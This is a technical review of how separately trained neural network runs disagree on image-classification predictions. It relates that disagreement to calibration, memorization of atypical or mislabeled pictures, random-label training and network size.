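The rate at which runs disagree is close to their error rate on the three small-image datasets, but much lower than their error rate on ImageNet and iNaturalist. Runs on ImageNet and iNaturalist must therefore share more mistakes than they would if their predictions were calibrated. Under calibration, a label that every run predicts must be correct, so each picture that all runs get wrong in the same way adds to the error without adding to the disagreement.

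Mislabeled test pictures have this effect because runs tend to agree on the correct label. Estimates of label errors in the ImageNet validation set range from about 6% to 11.1%. The gap between error and disagreement in Bhojanapalli's ImageNet runs is 8.8 points, so label errors could account for much of it. Neither group tested this, and networks can also share mistakes on correctly labeled pictures.

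Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error can be no larger than a measure of calibration error. For each fraction q, they take the labels predicted by that fraction of runs and find the difference between q and the share of those labels that are correct. The calibration error is the sum of these differences, weighted by how often each q occurs. In their experiment, it was 9.8 points for runs with different starting weights, while the gap was 3.0 points. When the runs had different training data, the calibration error was about half as large, and the gap was less than half as large.

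### The objection that calibration cannot be taken for granted

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when one would want to infer error from disagreement. They also point out that checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly.

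Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels. They have no theory of when calibration holds, but suggest that one may be able to assume it when test data resemble training data. Some of their results support this. When they trained on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, test error rose to between 50% and 60% but stayed within about 30% of the disagreement between runs on the same data. They also tested networks pretrained on ImageNet on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Disagreement roughly equalled test error for most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

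The ImageNet and iNaturalist figures favor Kirsch and Gal, since disagreement does not equal error there even though the test pictures are not deliberately different from the training ones. Their point about labels matters less for studying which examples runs disagree on, because those experiments have labels. In such experiments, the equality is useful mainly as a baseline, and disagreement well below the error rate means that runs share many of their mistakes.

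### How much the seed changes test accuracy

Jordan used calibration to predict how much test accuracy varies between seeds. The variance over a test set of n examples has two parts. One comes from luck on particular examples and equals the average of ε(1−ε) divided by n. The other comes from real differences in quality between runs and equals (1−1/n) times the variance of their true error rates.

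With two classes, the average of 2ε(1−ε) is the disagreement rate. Under calibration this equals the error rate, so the average of ε(1−ε) is half the error rate. If all runs are about equally good, the second part is negligible, and

variance of test accuracy ≈ error / 2n.

For an error rate of 10% on 10,000 examples, the predicted standard deviation is about 0.22 percentage points. The usual binomial formula gives 0.30 points because it treats every example as equally likely to be wrong. Jordan tested the prediction on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. It accounted for 99.6% of the differences in standard deviation between tasks, and its mean squared error for the variance was 70 times smaller than the binomial formula's. The result also means that, with two classes and calibrated runs, a second run repeats half of the first run's errors on average.

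With k classes, Jordan proves only that the variance is at least error/(nk), because two runs can predict different labels and both be wrong. The 64-epoch runs on ten-class CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 5.58%, so the minimum standard deviation is 0.075 percentage points. The measured value was 0.149, and the two-class formula would give 0.167.

The short formula fails when some runs are better than others. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a pre-trained language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Jordan estimated that real differences between runs had a standard deviation of 0.21 points in the smaller model and 2.08 in the larger. Most of the variation in the larger model therefore came from these differences, which the short formula leaves out.

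### Consequences for larger networks and for single examples

As long as runs stay calibrated, a change that halves test error should also halve the total label disagreement on held-out data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that disagreement followed even small differences in test error between networks trained with different widths, depths and batch sizes. But if calibration changes with network size, disagreement can fall faster or slower than error. For example, if runs of a larger network share more of their mistakes, they would disagree less than expected from their error rate.

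Feldman proves that the average memorization score over a training set equals the gap between training and test accuracy, up to a negligible difference. For networks that fit their training set perfectly, this gap is the test error. If the runs are also calibrated, the average memorization score, the test error and the held-out disagreement rate are all equal. The scores describe training pictures and the disagreement is on test pictures, so this equality doesn't mean that runs disagree on memorized examples.

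Calibration over a whole test set also doesn't guarantee calibration on part of it, such as the atypical pictures. On those pictures, disagreement could be well above or below the error rate, and it could rise with network size while disagreement over the whole set falls.

Runs that interpolate the training set have zero error and zero disagreement on it, so the equality between disagreement and error holds trivially there and doesn't show how differently the runs treat the examples they memorized.

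## Training on random or corrupted labels

A network trained on an ordinary image dataset memorizes some pictures and learns others from patterns common to their class, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between runs comes from memorization. Researchers isolate memorization by replacing every training label with a random one. The labels then have no relation to the pictures, and a network can fit them only by memorizing.

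With ten classes, a network that interpolates random labels matches the label of every training image, but it would match only about 10% of them if it had not trained on those images. The average memorization score is therefore about 0.9. In most of these experiments, every run uses the same random labels, so the finished runs agree on the whole training set.

The runs could still agree on every new picture, even though the labels are meaningless, if they all gave each new picture the label of the most similar training picture and used the same measure of similarity. If each run in effect picked a class at random, two runs would give different labels to 90% of new pictures. Correctness disagreement would not show most of this difference, because it can't exceed 20% between runs with 10% accuracy, so these experiments compare the predictions themselves.

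### Twenty networks trained on the same random labels

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained three groups of 20 small convolutional networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The first group trained on the original images and labels, the second on the original images with random labels, and the third on the original labels with each image replaced by random pixels. The networks within a group differed only in their starting weights.

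They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities that the networks assign to the classes. It uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is 0 when a network is certain of one class and largest when it gives every class the same probability. For M networks with predictions p_1 to p_M and average prediction p̄, the divergence is

JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m).

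Attri and Guth report the divergence between networks' predictions on a scale where 10 is the maximum for ten classes. The measure distinguishes confident disagreement from shared uncertainty. If one network is certain that a picture shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog, the average prediction is half cat and half dog, and the divergence is 3. If both networks give cat and dog equal probability, the average prediction is the same, but the divergence is 0.

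With true labels, the divergence between the networks' predictions stayed low on both training and test pictures. With random labels, their predictions for the training pictures diverged for a while during memorization and then became almost identical. On test pictures, the networks grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on, while their accuracy stayed near chance. The gap between training and test divergence was even larger with random pixels.

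Attri and Guth also calculated the divergence expected of 20 equally confident networks that each choose a class independently. The random-pixel networks came close to this value, but the random-label networks stayed below it. Real photographs may give the runs something in common even when the labels are meaningless. This evidence is weak because the calculation is a reference line, not a statistical test. In further experiments, the labels predicted for test pictures were spread evenly over the classes when the starting weights varied, as independent choices would be.

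Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, trained two copies of VGG11, an 11-layer image classifier, and two other networks on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels, until they fitted every training label. They then used an image generator to find pictures that maximized one network's output for a chosen class, and measured how far the other networks' predictions for those pictures differed from that network's. The difference was very small with true labels, even between architectures, but large with random labels, even between the two copies of VGG11.

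Gu and Tresp conclude that networks learn in one way but memorize in many. The claim about learning is too strong, since repeated runs on real CIFAR-10 labels give different labels to roughly 5% to 10% of test pictures. Their method would miss most of that disagreement because it compares networks on pictures that are especially clear examples for one of them. The claim about memorizing agrees with the results from the 20 networks.

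### Where the networks differ internally

Two networks can reach the same labels through different internal computations. Their units don't correspond one to one, so researchers compare whole layers. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted combinations of units in each network whose outputs are as strongly correlated as possible over the same pictures. The paper's version of CCA gives more weight to combinations that account for more of a layer's activity.

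In one experiment, five networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels and five with one fixed set of random labels. The early layers were about equally similar across all ten networks, probably because any network needs to detect edges and other simple features. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more alike than those trained on random labels. Two random-label networks were no more similar to each other than either was to a network trained on true labels, although they had memorized the same labels. The final outputs matched within each group on training images, but on test images they matched only among the networks trained on true labels.

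Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that CCA cannot detect meaningful similarity when a layer has more dimensions than there are pictures. This probably doesn't affect the CIFAR-10 comparison, because Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter over the picture, leaving far fewer dimensions than pictures. But Kornblith and colleagues also found that CCA does not reliably match corresponding layers in networks that started from different weights, whereas their own measure does. The test outputs confirm without CCA that random-label networks differ, but how much they differ is less certain.

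Morcos and colleagues found that, among networks trained on true labels, wider ones had more similar internal representations. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between CCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. The networks differed in width, so this correlation doesn't show that similar representations cause higher accuracy.

Partly corrupted labels affect the layers of a network differently. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained on the same labels from different starting weights. Its measure, information imbalance, finds each image's nearest neighbor in one network's representations and checks how near that neighbor is in the other's. The measure is close to 0 when the two networks have the same neighbors and close to 1 when their neighbors are unrelated. The paper applies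 it to test images in two small families of networks, one trained on MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10.

In very wide networks, new pictures had nearly the same neighbors in the last hidden layer in every run, even when some training labels were wrong. The raw class scores, which are computed from that layer, matched between runs only when the labels were clean. With corrupted labels, the mismatch rose to a level that depended on the share of wrong labels.

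This doesn't extend to labels that are all random. Umar and colleagues trained MNIST networks on random labels, then used the correct labels to train new classifiers on top of the networks' hidden layers. These classifiers were less accurate than classifiers built on a hidden layer of untrained random weights. Memorizing random labels had therefore made the hidden layers less useful for recognizing digits.

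### Whether runs memorize in the same order

Networks trained on natural data learn examples in a similar order, but two studies disagree about whether this also holds with random labels. Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 small networks on pictures of small mammals with shuffled labels. The share of networks that had fitted a given picture clustered around the average accuracy, whereas with true labels the pictures split into one group that nearly every network had fitted and another that almost none had. Their measure of this split, which is lower when the split is clearer, was at most 0.22 with true labels and at least 1.07 with shuffled ones.

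Pliushch and colleagues trained five DenseNet121 networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels and concluded that the networks agree on which pictures they fit early, explicitly contradicting Hacohen and colleagues. Agreement grew more slowly than with true labels, but it was higher than the minimum possible given the networks' accuracy. They infer that the order in which networks fit the pictures depends on the pictures' structure and not on the labels.

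Agreement above the minimum does not show that networks share a learning order, because networks with no shared order would also exceed the minimum by chance. Pliushch and colleagues report that agreement in their experiments also exceeds the level expected from independent networks, but they say this about their results in general, not about random labels specifically.

The two results may also reflect different degrees of sharing between runs. If some pictures are slightly easier to memorize than others, the fraction of networks that have fitted each picture will vary a little more than chance predicts, without splitting into two groups. Arpit and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 one-epoch runs. Random-noise inputs differed in difficulty only as much as chance predicts. Real digits with random labels differed more, though much less than digits with their real labels, possibly because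 some similar-looking digits get the same random label by chance, which makes them easier to fit together in every run.

Runs can also learn examples in a similar order but appear to disagree because they learn at different speeds. When Gu and Tresp trained VGG11 with ten seeds, the training curves were almost the same with true labels but clearly different with random ones. Networks trained on random labels learned slowly at first, then began to fit the labels quickly. If that slow period ends at different epochs in different runs, comparing the runs epoch by epoch will show less agreement than comparing them at equal accuracy. Neither Hacohen and colleagues nor Pliushch and colleagues reports an equal-accuracy comparison for random labels, so the evidence shows at most that any shared order is much weaker than on natural data.

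### How dataset size affects memorization

Attri and Guth also measured how wide a network has to be to fit random labels. They trained networks of eight widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 pictures, for at most 100 epochs. The required width rose roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of randomly labeled pictures. Doubling the pictures therefore requires about a third more width, or about 75% more parameters, since the number of parameters in these networks grows roughly as the square of the width. For random pixels the power was higher, between 0.5 and 0.7 in the main set of runs.

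Attri and Guth found that adding unrelated examples made each example easier to memorize in networks wide enough to fit all the labels. As the dataset grew, the network needed fewer epochs to reach 95% training accuracy. The number of epochs for n training examples closely followed the curve a + b/n. With a fixed batch size, a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, and b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. The table gives approximate values from this curve with b = 75,000.

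| Training examples | Epochs, true labels | Epochs, random labels | Epochs, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34 | 59 | 53 |
| 12,500 | 16 | 41 | 35 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 36 | 31 |

Attri and Guth take this as evidence that arbitrary associations are not memorized independently, and that updates from unrelated examples can speed up the memorization of any one of them. A simpler explanation, which the paper does not discuss, also fits the curve. Each update used 108 examples, so a + b/n epochs is about a·n/108 + b/108 updates. The second term is about 700 updates, whatever the size of the dataset. The network may therefore need a fixed period of general adjustment before it can fit anything, and then a constant number of presentations of each example. Unrelated examples would then help one another only by contributing to the same initial adjustment.

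The result is preliminary because each setting had a single run. When Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the dataset, the number of epochs still fell for random labels. For random pixels, this benefit disappeared on the larger datasets, and networks trained on a quarter or more of the data never fitted every example.

Arpit and colleagues reported the opposite trend in 2017. Fully connected networks with 4,096 units per layer needed more epochs to fit larger training sets, and the increase was much steeper when many of the inputs were random noise. The two studies used different architectures and accuracy targets. The earlier networks may also have been closer to the limit of what they could store, where every additional example makes the rest harder to fit.

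### From random labels to natural datasets

Most natural datasets have mostly correct labels, so the random-label results apply to them only if a few wrong labels have similar effects. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Distributional Generalization*. They labeled CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, then relabeled 30% of the training cats as objects, which changed 3% of all the labels. A network that fitted every training label classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects. It made few such errors on other animals, although its labels did not distinguish cats from dogs.

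The best strategy would have been to call every cat an animal, since 70% of the training cats had that label. The network instead reproduced the mixture of labels in its training data, much as if it had drawn a label at random for each cat. With fully random labels, the same tendency would spread test predictions evenly over the classes, and Attri and Guth report this even spread.

The experiment does not show whether different runs misclassify the same cats. Runs would never disagree about cats if they all labeled the same 30% as objects, but two runs would disagree on 42% of cats (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) if each mislabeled an independent random 30%. Nakkiran and Bansal prove that a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training picture, also reproduces label noise in this way. This classifier has no seed, so training it twice on the same data would give the same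 errors. Reproducing label noise is therefore consistent with runs making the same errors or different ones.

Other evidence suggests that neural networks are closer to the second. The 20 random-label networks made different predictions for new pictures, and Umar and colleagues found that class scores differed more between runs when more labels were wrong. Gu and Tresp found that the functions networks learned became steadily less alike as the share of random labels in the training data rose. None of these experiments measured how often runs predict different labels at the error rates of real datasets, where mistakes are also less random. But they do suggest that mislabeled training and test pictures affect disagreement differently. Runs tend to agree that a plain test cat labeled "dog" is a cat, but fitting many such labels in training can make them disagree about other cats.

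A network also seems to store wrong labels in a way that could let training runs disagree about them. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the training pictures wrong labels and looked for where the network stored them. Baldock and colleagues had found that predictions for mislabeled pictures settle only in the last layers, which suggested that those layers do the memorizing. To test this, Maini and colleagues reset one layer of a trained network to its starting weights, froze the others, and retrained that layer on correctly labeled pictures only. For most layers, including the last ones, the network still gave nearly all the mislabeled pictures their wrong labels. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

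They then switched off units one at a time, starting with the most important for a given picture, until the prediction changed. In a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, this took about 5 units for a mislabeled picture and 16 for a correctly labeled one, and the units were spread over several layers. Switching off the units for a mislabeled picture also did less damage to accuracy on other pictures. A memorized label seems to depend on a few specialized units, while an ordinary prediction uses many units that also help classify other pictures. The specialized units plausibly vary with the seed, but Maini and colleagues did not compare them across runs.

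In a further experiment, they assigned each training picture a small set of units that were active only when the network trained on that picture, along with units that were always active. Switching off the picture-specific units after training cut accuracy on the deliberately mislabeled CIFAR-10 training pictures from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on the training pictures with their original labels fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%, so the units that stored wrong labels had also been affecting predictions on new pictures. Most of the pictures with original labels that the network now misclassified were ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled in the original dataset.

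Maini and colleagues repeated the layer experiments without added label noise, using images with C-scores below 0.5 as the memorized examples. Memorization of these atypical images was also spread across layers, and the network could classify them correctly again after any one layer was retrained without them. In this respect, a network stores natural hard examples much as it stores random labels.

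Memorizing a correctly labeled atypical picture probably affects predictions on new pictures differently from memorizing a randomly labeled one. A random label contains no information about similar pictures, so each run can extend it differently. The correct label of an unusual ostrich also applies to other ostriches, and Feldman and Zhang found that memorizing such pictures makes networks more accurate on very similar ones. If most runs extend the ostrich label to the same similar pictures, memorizing it will reduce disagreement about them, whereas memorizing a wrong label tends to increase disagreement.

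## How disagreement changes as image classifiers grow

Memorizing correct labels and memorizing wrong ones seem to have opposite effects on disagreement, so the effect of making a network larger depends partly on which additional pictures it memorizes. Lukasik and colleagues estimated memorization scores for the same training pictures across many network sizes.

They trained ResNets at seven depths from 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at five depths from 18 to 152 layers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On ImageNet itself they trained MobileNets, a family of compact classifiers, at five widths from 0.35 to 1.25 times the standard. At each size, they used Feldman and Zhang's method to estimate the scores from 400 networks trained on random 70% subsets of the training data.

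### Average memorization rises until the network fits its labels

On CIFAR-100, the average memorization score rose with depth up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. The score measures the gap between in-sample and held-out accuracy, both of which improve as networks get deeper. In small networks, in-sample accuracy improves faster, so the gap widens. Once in-sample accuracy reaches about 100%, only held-out accuracy can keep improving, so the gap shrinks.

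Lukasik and colleagues also report the training and test accuracy of each CIFAR-100 network. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures. The final column gives the highest average correctness disagreement possible between two runs on the training images at the reported training accuracy.

| Layers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference | Highest possible disagreement on training pictures |
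|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 57% | 9 points | 45% |
| 14 | 82% | 65% | 17 points | 30% |
| 20 | 90% | 67% | 23 points | 18% |
| 32 | 98% | 69% | 29 points | 4% |
| 44 | 100% | 71% | 29 points | 0 |
| 56 | 100% | 71% | 29 points | 0 |
| 110 | 100% | 73% | 27 points | 0 |

Feldman proved that the average memorization score is almost equal to the gap between training and test accuracy. In the table, that gap is widest between 32 and 56 layers, but the average score peaked at 20. This is probably because the scores come from networks trained on only 70% of the pictures, which reach full training accuracy at a smaller size. If so, the average score peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training set, and the peak would move with the size of the dataset.

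On ImageNet, the average score rose with every increase in width. None of the five MobileNets reached 100% training accuracy, so they are probably all on the rising side of the peak. A family of networks large enough to fit ImageNet might show the same late decline as the CIFAR-100 networks, but the experiment did not include one.

The table also shows the only certain effect of size on disagreement. Two eight-layer networks each get a third of their training pictures wrong, so they could differ in correctness on as many as 45% of them. Two networks with 44 or more layers differ on practically none, so any further effect of size must appear on held-out or new pictures.

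To illustrate why larger networks memorize less on average, Lukasik and colleagues built a toy problem with points on a plane. One class formed a ring, and the other formed a larger ring around it plus a few outliers in the middle. They left out one of the outliers and trained networks with several seeds. Networks with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units drew separate islands around the remaining outliers, and the omitted point often fell outside them. Networks with four hidden layers of 500 units, which have many more weights, drew one connected region that also covered the omitted point. The point's memorization score fell as the networks grew. Because the toy problem has two dimensions and a photograph has thousands, it illustrates the explanation more than it tests it.

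### Scores crowd toward 0 and 1

As networks grew, more pictures had scores close to 0 and more had scores close to 1, a change that the average does not show. Lukasik and colleagues found this on all four datasets, and again when they widened a 32-layer ResNet in steps from a factor of 1 to a factor of 128. The pictures at each end also changed with network size. Many pictures that the smallest networks memorized were no longer memorized by the 110-layer one, and a smaller group changed from not memorized to memorized.

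Two held-out runs differ most on pictures with scores in the middle, so crowding of scores toward 0 and 1 should reduce disagreement even if the average score doesn't change. For example, with an average score of 0.3, held-out runs differ in correctness on 42% of the pictures if every picture scores 0.3, and on none if 30% score 1 and the rest score 0. This calculation is not in the paper. In general, two held-out runs differ on a picture with score m with probability 2m(1−m), which averages to 2μ(1−μ) − 2Var(m), where μ is the average score and Var(m) is the variance of the scores between pictures. Disagreement therefore falls as the variance rises if the average stays fixed.

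The number of memorized pictures can grow while the number of seed-sensitive ones shrinks. In an invented example, a small network has a memorization score of 0 on 60% of pictures, 0.5 on 30% and 1 on 10%. In a larger network, the shares are 72%, 8% and 20%. The larger network has twice as many fully memorized pictures and almost the same average score (0.24 against 0.25), but its held-out runs differ in correctness on 4% of pictures instead of 15%.

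In the real histograms, the networks differ in training subset as well as seed, so crowding lowers only the ceiling on the disagreement that the seed alone causes. The formula also fails for networks that don't fit their training labels. An eight-layer network that never learns a mislabeled picture, even when trained on it, gives that picture a score of 0, the same as an easy one. Comparisons between sizes are therefore more reliable from about 20 layers upward.

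Crowding is also hard to reconcile with the rule that calibrated runs disagree as often as they err. If 30% of held-out pictures scored 1 and the rest 0, no run's prediction on that 30% would match the label. Calibration across runs would then require that only a tiny share of runs predict any particular wrong label, so the wrong answers would have to be spread over many classes. If runs instead agreed on a few plausible wrong classes, they would disagree less than their error rate implies, and the shortfall would grow with network size. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that disagreement tracked test error across several widths and depths on CIFAR-10, so the effect was probably small at those sizes.

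### Which pictures larger networks memorize more

Lukasik and colleagues tracked each CIFAR-100 training image's score across the seven depths and sorted the resulting curves by shape. A cap-shaped curve rises and then falls. Because the scores are estimates, the researchers ignored changes smaller than a threshold, and they counted the curves using two different thresholds.

| Path of the score as depth grows | Changes under 0.05 ignored | Changes under 0.10 ignored |
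|---|---|---|
| Constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Increasing | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Decreasing | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Cap-shaped | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

These counts are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that larger models memorize most samples less. Decreasing paths make up 14.5% or 10.5% of the pictures, and increasing paths are more common in both columns. Cap-shaped paths fall once the network fits its labels, but counting them as decreasing brings the share to only 46% or 29%. The claim might still hold if many of the "constant" pictures also drift downward by less than the threshold, but we can't tell from the counts. Lukasik and colleagues kept the claim in the abstract of the journal version, published in 2024. It is safer to say that the average score falls slightly once networks can fit CIFAR-100, while a sizable minority of pictures become more memorized.

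The choice of threshold matters because the scores are noisy. A single score can have a chance error of up to 0.046, so the difference between two sizes can be off by up to about 0.065. A threshold of 0.05 is smaller than that, so some of the cap-shaped and "other" paths in the first column are probably noise. The number of "other" paths also drops sharply at the higher threshold, which fits this explanation.

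A picture's score can increase with network size for two reasons. Larger networks may fit a label that small ones can't, which raises the score even if networks trained without the picture treat it the same way at every size. Or networks of every size may fit the label, but the larger ones are less likely to predict it when trained without the picture.

Lukasik and colleagues looked at pictures of each type. Those with constant scores were mostly easy and scored low throughout. Those with decreasing or cap-shaped scores looked hard but correctly labeled. Those with increasing scores often showed several objects or had a wrong label. The researchers inspected examples themselves and did not use independent annotators, so they did not measure how many pictures with increasing scores are mislabeled.

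As networks grow, the memorization scores of some ambiguous pictures rise and those of others fall. The paper's explanation is that a picture can have several defensible labels that differ in difficulty. Small networks tend to predict the easier label, and larger ones shift toward the harder one. If the dataset contains the easier label, the larger network is wrong more often when the picture is held out of training, so the score goes up. If it contains the harder label, the score goes down.

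### What the predictions imply for disagreement

Lukasik and colleagues list the most common predictions of the 20-layer and 110-layer networks for some of the pictures whose scores changed most. The 20-layer network fits these pictures when it trains on them, so the wrong predictions must come from networks that had not trained on them. Treating the listed figures as shares of runs gives a rate of disagreement at each size, as calculated in the last three columns of the table. The label disagreement is approximate because the paper lists only the top three predictions.

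| Label in the dataset | Runs that predict it, 20 → 110 layers | Memorization score | Correctness disagreement | Label disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22% → 86% | 0.78 → 0.14 | 0.34 → 0.24 | 0.74 → 0.25 |
| Sunflower | 25% → 75% | 0.75 → 0.25 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.79 → 0.42 |
| Willow tree | 74% → 20% | 0.26 → 0.80 | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.40 |
| Telephone | 50% → 9% | 0.50 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.16 | 0.59 → 0.22 |
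| Shark | 78% → 40% | 0.22 → 0.60 | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.37 → 0.69 |

The smaller networks were split between "caterpillar", "plain" and "worm" on a picture of a plain, while the larger ones mostly agreed on the correct label. Memorization and disagreement both fell as the networks grew.

The last three pictures all became more memorized, but disagreement changed differently for each. For the telephone, the smaller networks were split between "telephone" and "television", while 88% of the larger ones predicted "television", so the larger networks agreed much more on an answer that is wrong according to the dataset. For the willow tree, the majority prediction changed from "willow tree" to "forest", which also describes the picture, and the amount of disagreement hardly changed. For the shark, the smaller networks were mostly right, but the larger ones' predictions were spread over "shark", "dolphin"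 and "whale", and label disagreement nearly doubled.

These cases were chosen because their scores moved most, so they don't show how common each pattern is. They do show that a picture's sensitivity to the seed doesn't consistently rise or fall as its memorization score rises.

For some pictures, the predictions didn't change with network size. Every held-out network of either size predicted "road" for one picture labeled "forest", so two such runs never disagree about it. Predictions for another picture, labeled "bee", were scattered. The smaller networks predicted "mouse" most often, 31% of the time, followed by "squirrel" and "possum". The 110-layer networks predicted "mouse" 44% of the time, but two runs would still give different labels about 70% of the time. "Bee" was not among the top three predictions at either size.

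### Decision boundaries across network width

Comparing two runs on individual pictures gives only a few thousand points of comparison. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared runs on blends of pictures instead. They chose three CIFAR-10 training pictures at random and recorded the label that each network gave to 2,500 points on the plane through them, where every point is a blend of the three. They repeated this for 500 such triplets. Their reproducibility score is the share of points to which two networks give the same label, so one minus the score is label disagreement on blended pictures.

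Wider convolutional networks had higher scores, and the widest in the study had the highest of all. The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022) allows a comparison with ordinary test pictures. Runs of ResNet-18 gave the same label to 83.7% of points blended between pictures, and runs of the widest WideResNet to 86.6%. On real test pictures the figures were 96.0% and 96.2%. Greater width therefore visibly increased agreement on blended points but made almost no difference on real pictures. The comparison is loose because the two networks also differ in depth and each figure comes from three runs.

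The training recipe mattered at least as much as network width. ResNet-18 scored 79.8% with the Adam optimizer, 83.7% with plain stochastic gradient descent, and 87.2% when the researchers added sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. Adding it raised the score more than moving to the widest network did.

To isolate the effect of width, Somepalli and colleagues varied the number of filters in ResNet-18 from a width setting of 1 to the standard 64, training each network for 4,000 epochs. They trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels and again with 20% of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones. With the corrupted labels, test error fell as width grew to 4, rose to a peak at about 10, and then fell again. This pattern is called double descent, and the peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just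 fit its training labels.

Two runs were most alike when the network was very narrow or very wide. Near the interpolation threshold, their decision regions broke into many small pieces, in different places in each run. With clean labels, agreement between runs still dipped slightly in the same range, though test error showed no peak. Changing the random data sampling while keeping the starting weights fixed gave a similar curve, so the instability does not depend on which source of randomness varies. Earlier studies cited by Somepalli and colleagues likewise found that overall prediction variance falls as networks widen past the threshold.

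The fate of the mislabeled pictures is what connects this to memorization:

- At width 4, the network did not fit the mislabeled pictures to their assigned labels.
- At width 10, it fitted most of the correctly labeled pictures and some of the mislabeled ones. The mislabeled pictures that it did fit lay right beside a decision boundary, where a small change in the weights could flip them.
- At width 64, it fitted almost all of them, and each lay in the middle of a smooth region with its wrong label.

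The researchers also measured how far one can move from a picture in a random direction before the predicted label changes. Beyond the threshold, this distance grew with width for both correctly labeled and mislabeled pictures, though it stayed much shorter for the mislabeled ones. The pockets around wrong labels therefore grew while test error was falling. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that the peak in test error comes mostly from unnecessary fragmentation of the boundaries and not from these pockets. This inference is reasonable, but random directions in pixel space rarely lead to natural pictures, so a pocket that is larger in those directions need not contain more natural pictures.

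These results agree with the arithmetic on crowded scores. Past the threshold, larger networks memorized more wrong labels and their runs became more alike. The relation was different before the threshold, where runs differed most as networks were just starting to fit the mislabeled pictures. Disagreement rose from width 4 to width 10 and fell from width 10 to width 64, so a study that compared only two widths could find either trend.

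The design probably makes the wide networks look more alike than they are on new pictures. Every plane passes through three training pictures, and all runs that interpolate give those three the same labels, so these runs must agree on part of each plane. The scores are also averaged over planes rather than computed separately for planes with a mislabeled corner, where memorization should matter most. In Umar and colleagues' experiments with corrupted labels, the class scores of very wide networks still differed between runs. Both findings can be right if wide networks mostly agree on the top label and differ in how they score the others.

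### Training a small network on a large one's predictions

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to match the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Lukasik and colleagues used it to test whether the pictures that large networks memorize are worth memorizing. With a 110-layer teacher and a 32-layer student on CIFAR-100, distillation lowered the student's training accuracy from 98% to 95% and raised its test accuracy from 69% to 73%. It also lowered the student's average memorization score, with the drop concentrated in the pictures that an ordinary 32-layer network memorized most strongly. Of the pictures whose scores fell, 97.2% were on increasing paths, compared with 17.5% of all pictures.

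The pictures the student no longer memorized were mainly ambiguous or mislabeled, and the student generalized better. This is consistent with Feldman's theory, in which fitting wrong labels on typical pictures does not improve generalization.

Distillation may also reduce disagreement between seeds. Somepalli and colleagues found that a distilled student's decision regions were almost always closer to its teacher's than those of an identically initialized network trained normally. Students of one teacher should then also be closer to each other, though the paper compares each student only with its teacher. Datta and colleagues saw less disagreement between seeds in text classifiers trained on averaged predictions. However, a distilled student no longer fits every training label, so two students can disagree about training images on which two ordinary large networks cannot.

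### Size and the ranking of difficult pictures

If growth only made every picture somewhat easier, the same pictures would stay the hardest, and as seed-sensitive pictures became easy, harder ones would become seed-sensitive in a predictable order. Kwok and colleagues tested whether size changes the relative difficulty of pictures. They trained 20 copies each of several variants of two architectures on CIFAR-10, including a ResNet-20 with four times the width, a deeper ResNet, a VGG network (an older convolutional design) with a quarter of the width, and a shallower VGG. They then tested, for each picture, whether its average difficulty score differed between two variants by more than the variation between runs could explain.

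Larger differences in parameter count were weakly associated with more significant changes in difficulty. Many pairs of similarly sized networks also produced marked changes, and switching from ResNet to VGG had a stronger effect than making a ResNet deeper. The pictures most sensitive to the choice of network were visibly harder than the least sensitive ones. For most difficulty scores, the eight most sensitive pictures were enough to tell whether a run used a ResNet-20 or a VGG-16.

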